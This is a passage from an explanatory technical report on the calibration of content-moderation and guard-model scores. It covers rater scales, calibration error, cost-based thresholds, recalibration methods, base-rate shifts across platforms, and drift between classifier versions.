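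A stronger test is to change the raters and check whether the distances stay the same. Sachdeva and Boudol (*Rating the Raters*, 2026) gave the Berkeley questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and built a new scale from their answers on up to 5,990 comments. The models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people had, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. The spacing of the questions matched at the lower end, around respect, attack and insult, but at the upper end, dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale.

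Only the upper end of the logit scale stretched, so the difference in spacing isn't just a difference in units. More consistent raters would have stretched the whole scale. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do, while applying the general hate speech label more broadly. Their result shows that the distances depend on who answers the questions, though it doesn't prove that the scale fails among human raters.

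Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take more severity than moving from "neutral" to "agree", but the models' step values for dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order, so some middle grades were never the most likely answer at any severity. The corpus's creators had found a similar problem in people's answers about genocide and had merged them into two options. Ordinary agreement statistics would not have revealed the models' problem, because their Krippendorff's alpha for violence was 0.758, which indicates good agreement.

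When Sachdeva and Boudol placed the models on the human scale, all nine were less strict than the median person about what counts as hateful, so they called more content hateful. Asking the questions in reverse order made four models significantly stricter, and for GPT-OSS 120B it cut the odds of choosing a higher grade nearly in half. All nine models gave higher grades than expected to comments about Muslims, and most gave lower grades than expected to comments about gay people. A single strictness value per model can't correct for these differences.

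*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) sets a weaker standard for safety ratings than equal steps between grades. A higher grade from a rater should mean a higher probability that the true severity exceeds any given level, and the rater's grades should distinguish between levels. Ratings that meet this standard are good enough for a threshold but not for an average. A developer who replaces human raters with language models can expect a similar ranking of comments, but average severity could change because the models space their grades differently, even if the content is the same.

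## Are the scores calibrated probabilities?

A classifier's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often content is harmful. For example, 80% of the comments scored 0.8 would be harmful, as would 30% of those scored 0.3. Training on yes/no labels is meant to produce such probabilities, but checking whether it did requires comparing the scores with labels for new content.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it to show that neural networks had become more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. To compute it, sort the items into groups with similar scores, called bins. In each bin, find the gap between the average score, s, and the share of items that are harmful, h. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items, n, out of the total, N:

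error = Σ (n / N) × |h − s|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 items a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.2.

| Score | Items | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each bin holds half the items, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Both scores are too high, but the error would be the same if they were too low by the same amounts.

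### From costs to a threshold

With calibrated scores, a platform can calculate its threshold from the costs of its mistakes. Let F be the cost of flagging a harmless item and M the cost of missing a harmful one. If an item has probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p) × F on average and leaving it up costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8.

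A platform that applied the threshold of 0.2 to the classifier in the table would flag all 200 items. Flagging the 100 items scored 0.2 would produce 90 false flags, for a loss of 90. Leaving them up would produce ten misses, for a loss of 40. The formula is correct, but the platform has treated the score of 0.2 as a probability when the actual probability is 0.1.

The formula also assumes that every miss is equally bad. If missing a death threat is worse than missing an insult, the platform also needs an estimate of severity.

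### What a low error can hide

Studies of guard models usually calculate calibration error from the guard's confidence in its label, not from the harm score. A harm score of 0.1 then becomes a "safe" label with 90% confidence, and the researchers check how often labels with that confidence are correct.

Pooling "safe" and "unsafe" labels when measuring calibration can hide mistakes. Suppose a guard labels 100 items "unsafe" with 90% confidence, and 80 of those labels are correct. It labels another 100 "safe" with 90% confidence, and all of those are correct. Since 180 of the 200 labels are correct, accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, and the calibration error is zero. But the harm scores are 0.9 for the first group, of which 80% are harmful, and 0.1 for the second, of which none are. Both scores are too high by 0.1. The errors cancel in the pooled measure because the guard is overconfident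 about "unsafe" and underconfident about "safe".

Splitting the results by the true label doesn't solve this. *Safety-Flag* does so for the language model Llama-3.1-8B and finds an error of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, mostly because the model flagged 85% of the harmless items. Even perfectly calibrated scores can look bad on this test, because every harmless item scored 0.9 counts as a mistake. Grouping items by harm score is better.

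Calibration error averaged over all items can also be a poor guide to the scores near a threshold, especially when harm is rare. Suppose 950 of a thousand comments score 0.02, and 2% of them are harmful. The other 50 score 0.8, and half of them are harmful. The average calibration error is only 1.5%, but if a platform deletes everything scoring 0.8 or above, half of its deletions will be mistakes, when a score of 0.8 implies that only a fifth would be.

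A classifier can also be well calibrated without being useful. If 7.6% of comments are toxic, a program that scores every comment 0.076 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish any comment from another. Of the five models in the main ranking in *Safety-Flag*, the one with the lowest error (12.7%) missed 54% of harmful items.

Small test sets make calibration look worse than it is. If ten items each score 0.8 and have an 80% chance of being harmful, the share that are harmful will still differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, just by chance.

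### Nine guards on twelve datasets

The broadest study of calibration in guard models is by Liu and colleagues, who tested nine guards from 2023 and 2024. They used seven sets of prompts, four sets of AI responses and one set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Even the best guards had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge).

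Each guard's error also varied greatly between datasets. For the first Llama Guard, it ranged from 9.0% on prompts published by OpenAI to 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help. All 239 HarmBench prompts are harmful, so only a score of 1 would be calibrated there. Llama Guard missed 49.8% of them. Even if it had scored all of those 0, they would account for only 49.8 points of the error, so at least 18 points must come from prompts that it correctly flagged but scored too low.

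Another of the seven prompt sets also contains only harmful prompts, and these two sets affect which guard looks best. Without them, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1%, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest, at 15.5%. A platform whose traffic is mostly harmless would learn more from the other five sets.

Most of the guards were overconfident, except MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards. The guards were more often wrong when they called something safe. On one prompt set, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2.4% of safe prompts but missed 43.3% of unsafe ones. When mistakes like these come with high confidence, low-scoring content is harmful more often than its scores imply, and a threshold calculated from how bad each kind of error is will let too much harmful content through.

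Guo and colleagues offer a likely explanation for overconfidence. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores closer to 0 and 1. In one of their image experiments, this further training lowered the share of wrong labels on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse, because the network had fitted the training examples too closely.

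Jailbreaks made calibration worse, particularly for prompts. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of its labels can be wrong, so much of the calibration error must come from correct labels with too little confidence.

When guards judged responses to jailbreaks, their calibration depended on which AI model had written the response. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. WildGuard's was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's responses perform poorly on other models' styles, and Llama Guard's training responses came from Llama models. But each of these models supplied only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is chance.

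All nine guards had an error of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses, because GPT-4 had clearly refused the requests and refusals are easy to classify. If a developer switches to a chatbot that refuses less clearly, the same guard's scores could become unreliable.

### Guards from 2025 and 2026

Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets that the paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, was not trained on. The table shows six of the guards, with AUPRC as the measure of ranking.

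| Guard | Average AUPRC | Average calibration error | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7% | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3% | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% |
| WildGuard | 92.7% | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 90.6% | 11.8% | 2.5% to 29.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1% | 12.7% | 3.4% to 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% |

Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has a larger calibration error than Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard ranks content best but has the largest calibration error of the six. LLaDA-Guard's score instead compares how well the model can reconstruct hidden words in the text under two assumptions, that the text is unsafe and that it is safe. The formula that turns this comparison into a probability assumes that half of all content is unsafe, which is not true of most platforms.

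Calibration errors from different studies aren't directly comparable, even for the same guard and dataset. On OpenAI's prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an error of 13.9% in Liu and colleagues' study and 7.1% in Lek and colleagues'. The two teams may have extracted the scores or binned them differently. A vendor that advertises an error of 7% should explain how it calculated that figure.

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested fast models designed to return a probability for a decision instead of writing text. The company behind one of these models, Jev, advertises the model's probabilities as well calibrated. Jev's error was 3.4% on one set of moderation prompts and 18.3% on another. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, used through an interface for decisions, had errors of 10.3% and 29.7% on the same sets.

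Messoudi and Mansar also tested what happens when developers treat these scores as probabilities. If scores are calibrated and a developer allows only items scoring below 0.15, at most 15% of the allowed items should be harmful. They tried six such limits, from 5% to 50%, with nine models, although they didn't run every model on every dataset. The share of bad decisions exceeded the limit in 105 of 250 cases, or 42%. Some of those cases involved filtering documents rather than moderating content, but the same reasoning applies.

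A classifier can rank prompts well even when its scores are useless as probabilities. On a set of prompts that was half *prompt injections* (attempts to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions), the small version of Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.968. But with a threshold of 0.15, it allowed all the safe prompts and over 90% of the attacks. Its developers may not have trained it to catch quite this kind of attack, which could explain the low scores. When Messoudi and Mansar used labelled examples to choose a threshold, only 13.5% of the prompts it allowed were attacks, and it still allowed 93.1% of the safe prompts.

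Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can leave almost no room to choose a threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false positives to 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. The researchers' own guard, which gives a label without reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), reasoning generally improved AUC, but models did better without it when the false positive rate had to stay below 1%.

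### Correcting the scores

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the classifier. The simplest method is *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw value z by the same positive number, T, before applying the sigmoid:

corrected score = σ(z / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which helps if they are too extreme, while a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1.

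Temperature scaling divides every raw value by the same positive number, T, so it never changes the ranking. It also doesn't change any value's sign, so the same items score above 0.5 before and after. Any other threshold has to change to keep flagging the same items. With T = 2, an item needs an original score of 0.94 to get a corrected score of 0.8, so a platform that kept its threshold at 0.8 would flag fewer items.

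*Platt scaling* adds a shift, b:

corrected score = σ(a × z + b)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as Platt scaling with the shift b set to zero. The shift matters for the classifier with the 15% error, whose scores of 0.9 and 0.2 should be 0.7 and 0.1. Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 takes a temperature T of about 2.6, but lowering 0.2 to 0.1 takes a T of about 0.6, so no single temperature can fix both. Platt scaling corrects both with a = 0.85 and b = −1.02. Platt scaling keeps the ranking of items as long as a is positive, but it can change which items score above 0.5.

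In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling reduced the errors of six general-purpose language models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. The original scores were so extreme that the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. The label-only guard without reasoning needed less correction, and its error fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller improvements, probably because they chose each guard's temperature on one set of prompts, XSTest, and then applied it to all the others. *Safety-Flag* had used two halves of the same pool of items. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the temperature with 100 examples from the same source as the test prompts, Llama Guard 3's error fell from 20.5% to 16.4%, compared with 20.4% using the XSTest temperature. On responses from that source, the XSTest temperature raised the error from 11.1% to 13.0%,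 while the better-matched one lowered it to 8.6%.

*Contextual calibration* needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard a blank input, such as a single space, to see which label it favours. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. The developer treats this preference as a bias, divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A prompt that scored 0.40 for "unsafe" would then score 0.86. With two labels, this has the same effect as adding a constant to every raw value, so it also preserves the ranking.

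The weakness of this method is that a blank prompt is safe, so a guard that calls it safe isn't necessarily biased. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, and correcting for that would raise a harm score of 0.05 to 0.91. Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works impressively well for prompts, but that conclusion depends heavily on the two datasets with no harmless prompts, where raising every score can only help. The table gives the average errors with and without those datasets.

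| Guard | All seven sets: original | Temperature | Contextual | Five mixed sets: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.1% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 18.7% | 19.9% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
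| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 16.8% | 33.7% |

Contextual calibration improves five of the six guards across all seven sets, but only two on the five mixed sets. Temperature scaling rarely makes calibration much worse on the mixed sets, though its averages are slightly too favorable because they include XSTest.

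On responses, temperature scaling reduced the average error for eight of the nine guards. The exception was MD-Judge, whose error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. This makes sense, since MD-Judge wasn't overconfident before scaling. Contextual calibration increased the average error for seven of the nine, and MD-Judge's rose to 33.3%.

None of these corrections can separate items that already have the same score. If a reasoning guard scores everything 0 or 1, a developer could replace those numbers with better probabilities, such as 0.05 and 0.9, but the items would still fall into only two groups. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, makes the same point about scores that have collapsed to the extremes.

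Developers can also improve calibration during training. The training that Pinneri and Louizos used to make scores more consistent across paraphrases also reduced the calibration error of the Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained with a calibration term in its loss. The guard classified an item only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, and otherwise referred it to a human or a stronger model. On three kinds of input absent from its training data, it classified 73% to 78% of items itself. A version trained without the calibration term classified far fewer, although it did well on those.

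### What could OpenAI's claim mean?

When OpenAI announced calibrated scores in 2024, it said they represented probabilities "more accurately", which only compares them with the previous model's scores. The claim would be true if calibration error had fallen from 30% to 20%, for example, but the scores would still be poor estimates of probability.

OpenAI didn't say what content it calibrated the scores on. The share of harmful items at a given score depends on what people post, so scores that are calibrated for one platform can be miscalibrated for another. OpenAI says it built the training data from de-identified real-world content, synthetic examples and *active learning*, in which people typically label the items that are hardest for a model to classify. Such a mixture is good for training but doesn't resemble any one customer's traffic. OpenAI may have calibrated the scores on something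 more typical, such as requests to its own service, but even those would poorly represent what people post in a children's game or a forum for war veterans.

The claim also depends on who decides what counts as a violation. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) points out that a classifier can predict exactly how people's judgements split and still fail a calibration test. Suppose 70% of readers object to each of 100 comments, and a classifier correctly predicts this by scoring every comment 0.7. If the test uses majority votes, all 100 comments count as harmful, and the calibration error is 30 percentage points.

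OpenAI's statement refers to its own policies, so its scores should presumably match the verdicts of reviewers who apply those policies. A customer with different rules needs the probability that a message breaks those rules instead. For example, a nurse's description of a wound could correctly score 0.9 for violence under OpenAI's broad definition, but on a hospital's messaging service, it might be that almost no messages with that score break the hospital's rules.

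Customers can therefore take the claim to mean that the new scores fit OpenAI's labels better than the old ones did, on some content that OpenAI chose. Before using a score of 0.2 or 0.8 as a probability in the cost formula, a customer would need to label a sample of its own content under its own rules and check how often items with that score break those rules.

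## Does a threshold keep its meaning when the content changes?

A platform that has checked its scores against its own labels knows how a threshold of 0.7 performs on the content it sampled. It may then apply the same threshold to other content, such as private messages instead of news comments, or to the same comment section in an election year. The classifier still gives any particular text the same score, but harm may be more or less common, and the harmful and harmless texts may look different.

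### When harm becomes rarer

Suppose a threshold of 0.7 catches 90% of harmful comments and flags 5% of harmless ones. On one forum 10% of comments are harmful, and on another 1% are. The table shows the results for a thousand comments from each forum.

| | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
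| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The false positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from harmless comments, but on the second forum about five in six flags are mistakes.

The probability attached to a single score falls as well. Say the scores are calibrated on the first forum, so that 70% of comments scoring 0.7 are harmful there. We can work out what 0.7 means on the second forum by using odds:

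1. A probability of 0.7 is odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33.
2. The base rate on the first forum is odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. Dividing 2.33 by 0.111 gives 21, so a harmful comment is 21 times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.7.
3. The base rate on the second forum is odds of 0.01 / 0.99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 21 gives odds of 0.212, which is a probability of about 0.18.

The only correction needed is to divide the odds by 11, which is the same as subtracting 2.4 from the classifier's raw value. Platt scaling can do this by adjusting only its shift. On the second forum, a comment needs a score of 0.96 to have a 70% chance of being harmful.

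The platform should raise its threshold to 0.96 if it chose 0.7 because it considers a wrongful deletion 2.3 times as bad as a miss. If it chose 0.7 to avoid interrupting more than 5% of harmless comments, it can keep that threshold.

### Two assumptions about what stays the same

This calculation assumes that harmful comments have the same distribution of scores on both forums, and that harmless comments do too. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) contrasts this assumption with a stable calibration curve, which means that the same share of comments scoring 0.7 is harmful on every forum.

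It is reasonable to assume stable score distributions when the class comes first and produces the text. Wu and Resnick's example is a buyer who already has an opinion of a product and then writes a review. A forum might come close to this if a group of trolls began posting ten times as often without changing what they wrote.

A stable calibration curve makes more sense when the text comes first and people then judge it, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful. Wu and Resnick think many social media settings work like this, because a writer's words cause readers to see a message as toxic. If a news site ran fewer political stories, the curve might hold, because readers would object to any given comment as often as before, even though heated comments would become rarer.

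The next table applies each assumption to the invented classifier. In the last column, the share of comments scoring above the threshold falls to a fifth of what it was, but flagged comments are as likely to be harmful as before, and so are unflagged ones.

| Per thousand comments | Original forum | Same score distributions | Same calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 10 | 29 |
| Flagged | 135 | 59 | 27 |
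| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 0.9% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% | 67% |

If the distributions are stable, both error rates stay the same at a given threshold, but precision falls. If the curve is stable instead, precision stays the same, but the false negative rate nearly quadruples because a larger share of the remaining harmful comments score low. With a full range of scores, a stable curve would keep precision only roughly the same, since the flagged comments might cluster closer to the threshold, where fewer are harmful.

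The two assumptions can't both hold if the base rate changes. The odds that a comment with a given score is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by a number, such as the 21 above, that depends only on the two distributions. If the distributions stay the same and the base rate falls, the calibration curve has to fall too, except at scores where harm is certain or impossible.

It is also possible that neither holds. Wu and Resnick point out that the calibration curve can change even if readers always judge the same words the same way. Suppose friendly swearing and veiled threats both score 0.6, and 20% of the swearing and 80% of the threats are harmful. A comment that scores 0.6 then has a 35% chance of being harmful if three-quarters of the comments with that score are swearing, and a 65% chance if three-quarters are threats.

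### The cost of the wrong assumption

Wu and Resnick used simulations to test how much a wrong assumption affects estimates of the share of a large dataset that is toxic. Each simulation had an original dataset and a new one, each with 20,000 items. They took labels for up to 2,000 of the original items, spread across the range of scores, and fitted a calibration curve. They then estimated the share of positive (for example, toxic) items in the new dataset in two ways. One method applied the old curve to the new scores and averaged the resulting probabilities. The other assumed stable distributions and searched for the mix of positive and negative items that best reproduced the new scores.

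| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable distributions | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Estimates made with the right assumption were all within two percentage points of the true value, but the wrong assumption produced errors of three to seven points with the strong classifier and 36 to 65 points with the weak one.

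The estimate of 98% comes from a classifier whose scores carried very little information. Its lowest-scoring items had about a 27% chance of being positive, and its highest-scoring ones about 38%. Scores in the new dataset were much higher, although the true share of positive items had risen only from 31% to 33%. Since positive and negative items had nearly the same scores, no modest change in the mix could explain the rise, so the method estimated that almost all the items were positive. The estimate of 23.9% is too low because the old curve still gave each score a probability suited to the original dataset, although the share of positive items had tripled from 20% to 60%.

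The same reasoning applies to thresholds. A change in the base rate most affects the meaning of scores in the uncertain middle range. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless content almost perfectly gives few items such scores, while a weak one gives them to most items. The simulations were also easier than real conditions, because one of the two assumptions was always exactly true.

### The same score on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube

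Wu and Resnick then tested Perspective API on comments about news stories from August 2021. Crowd workers in the United States labelled 3,460 comments: 1,144 from Reddit, 1,154 from Twitter and 1,162 from YouTube. Five workers judged each comment using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and the majority judgement became its label.

On all three platforms, the calibration curve was below the diagonal, meaning that comments were toxic less often than their scores indicated. For example, fewer than half of the comments scoring 0.5 were toxic. The rarity of toxic comments could explain much of this gap if, as Hartmann and colleagues say, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If toxic and non-toxic comments each kept the same distribution of scores, a score of 0.5 that meant a 50% chance of toxicity in that dataset would mean only a 10% chance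 where a tenth of comments are toxic.

The curves were similar, but a YouTube comment scoring 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. Topic probably doesn't explain the difference, because Wu and Resnick collected equal numbers of comments from each platform on each story. The platforms' different base rates may explain part of it. Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.9% of the YouTube comments in 2022 were toxic, compared with 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit, although these estimates depend on the same curves.

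In May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective had begun to return much lower scores for many comments. They used their labelled sample to fit a calibration curve for each version. After the change, the same score meant a higher chance of toxicity, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged fewer comments than before, and a larger share of those flagged would have been toxic.

The change also gave Wu and Resnick a rough test of the two assumptions, because toxicity itself probably didn't jump or collapse in the week that Perspective changed. Estimates that assumed a stable curve moved only slightly, while those that assumed stable distributions dropped sharply. They take this as one reason to prefer the stable curve for this task. That's reasonable, but nobody had labelled comments from 2022, so the smoother estimates could still have been wrong. The choice of assumption also determined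 whether Twitter or Reddit was estimated to be more toxic by the end of the year.

### From social media posts to chatbot conversations

Developers often use classifiers built for social media to screen chatbots. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% of the prompts were toxic. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective was correct on 90.9% of the prompts it flagged but missed 97.3% of the toxic ones. OpenAI's classifier, using its built-in decisions, was correct on 84.3% of the prompts it flagged and missed 88.3% of the toxic ones.

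Both classifiers missed many toxic prompts because these often look like ordinary questions or instructions, unlike toxic posts, which tend to be openly abusive. About a quarter of the toxic prompts were jailbreaks, and Perspective flagged only 1.2% of those. A developer who checked only the flagged prompts would not have seen these misses and would have concluded that both classifiers were working well.

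Perspective's ranking held up much better than its threshold. Among 720 prompts in a trial, Lin and colleagues found that about 60% scored below 0.04, including only one of the 48 toxic prompts. A threshold of 0.04 would have caught nearly all the toxic prompts, but only around 17% of the roughly 280 prompts it flagged would have been toxic. Lowering the threshold would therefore not have matched the performance of 0.7 on social media. Both companies have updated their classifiers since 2023, so the exact figures are out of date.

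A threshold can change its meaning even within one conversation. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran two classifiers on messages from 142,808 publicly shared conversations. They used a threshold of 0.1 for Unitary's Detoxify, carried over from WildChat, an earlier collection of chatbot conversations, and the built-in flags for OpenAI's classifier.

| Share of messages flagged | Detoxify | OpenAI |
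|---|---|---|
| Written by users | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Written by chatbots | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Detoxify rated people more than twice as toxic as the chatbots, but OpenAI's classifier rated the chatbots slightly worse. Yan and colleagues suspect that the two classifiers are calibrated differently for users' writing and chatbots' writing. That is plausible, but without human labels they couldn't tell which classifier was closer to the truth. The classifiers may also count different things as toxic.

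### From test sets to live traffic

A threshold's false positive rate depends on the kind of harmless content being scored, though not on the base rate of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a system for protecting a chatbot against jailbreaks wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A chemistry tutoring service couldn't use either figure to predict the false positive rate on its own students' questions. Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on the MMLU and GPQA questions, so some of the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

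The share of harmless prompts that a threshold flags also changes when developers move from curated test prompts to real ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors, most of which examine a chatbot's internal activity as it reads a prompt. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on which of four chatbots it was protecting. The detectors also flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts from WildChat in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot.

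Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold using only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance alone could have pushed the false positive rate to about 9%. Most of the false positive rates on ToxicChat were still higher than that. For the detector with the 27.2% rate, they also set a threshold using an equally small sample of real prompts, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts than the Dolly threshold did. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat also worked better on ToxicChat than Dolly's did. Real users' prompts evidently have more in common with each other than with curated instructions. On the forum where 1% of content is harmful, a false positive rate of 27.2% would reduce the invented classifier's precision from 15% to about 3%.

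Precision usually falls more, because test sets contain far more harm than live traffic. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that hate speech made up 0.16% of Nigerian tweets, compared with 31% of the items in English test sets. If the score distributions for hateful and non-hateful content stay the same, this difference divides the odds that an item with a given score is hateful by about 280. A score that meant a 90% chance of hate speech in the test set would mean a 3% chance on live tweets.

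*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022 and found that an average of 0.7% were hateful. The classifiers' average precision, also called AUPRC, had a mean of 87.2% on short test sentences written to probe for known weaknesses, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Some of this drop is due to the rarity of hateful tweets, since a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the proportion of items that are hateful.

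The harmless tweets were also harder to tell apart from the hateful ones. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hate speech, and they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000. Raising the threshold doesn't help much when many of the highest-scoring tweets are insults that the policy allows. To catch more than 80% of the hate speech, a platform using the best of these classifiers would have to send at least 10% of all tweets to human reviewers.

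Calibration can also get worse on live traffic. Yadav found that a language model's toxicity scores had an average calibration error of 25 percentage points across a large set of comments, but 33 points on comments in their natural proportions. Fitting a new calibration curve reduced the 33-point error to 13 points.

A live system can have high precision and still miss most harmful posts. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and found that Bluesky had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful ones. The researchers used their own judgment of harm, which may have been stricter than Bluesky's. Bluesky's system also includes human moderators. Even so, a platform that rechecks only the posts it labelled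 will not find out how many harmful posts it missed.

Some researchers therefore choose a new threshold for each platform. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on an Indian platform, counted posts as toxic when Perspective scored them above 0.2, partly because toxic posts were rare. Rarity alone is a reason to raise a threshold if the aim is precision, so a threshold as low as 0.2 suggests that toxic posts on this platform also received low scores.

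Pinterest has had more success in reusing one calibration curve. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how often users see certain content, including safety-related content. A language model labels a sample of live traffic, and Pinterest regularly updates the curve from those labels. In about 300 checks against fresh labels, the estimate from those labels fell within the system's 95% margin of error 92% of the time. The curve also worked across countries.

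The curve was less accurate when Pinterest deliberately removed high-scoring items. It put the reductions in targeted content from two such filters at 27% and 36%, while fresh labels put them at about 19% and 24%. Sampling error could account for some of the gap. Xu and colleagues also warn against using one curve for every subject. At the same classifier score, an image may be more likely to be AI-generated if it appears under art than under home decor, so the same threshold would have a different precision in each.

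## Does a threshold survive a new version of the classifier?

When a provider retrains its classifier, a platform's decisions can change even if its content, rules and threshold stay the same. A comment that scored 0.8 last year may score 0.5 this year. This is *drift*, a change over time in the scores that a service gives to the same content. Moving the threshold can undo only some kinds of drift.

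### Same order or new order

Six of the ten invented comments show the difference. Version A subtracts 1 from every raw value. Version B recognises jokes and coded insults better than the old version did.

| Comment | Harmful? | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People like you should be beaten in the street." | yes | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "I'll kill you if you eat the last slice, lol" | no | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
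| "You are a worthless idiot and everyone here hates you." | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| "Go back to where you came from." | yes | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| "Damn, that final was brutal. Loved it." | no | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| "Some families just lower the tone of a street." | yes | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.65, the old version flags the first four comments and version A flags only the first two. Lowering version A's threshold to 0.41 restores the old decisions, just as moving the threshold did when the two forums' scores were replaced by their square roots. If an update keeps the items in the same order, some new threshold will always restore the old decisions.

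No threshold can make version B reproduce the old decisions. Any threshold low enough to flag the pizza joke would also flag the football fan's comment and the remark about families, neither of which the old version flagged. But at 0.65, version B flags all four harmful comments and neither of the harmless ones, so its decisions are better than the old ones. Another update could just as easily make the ordering of comments worse.

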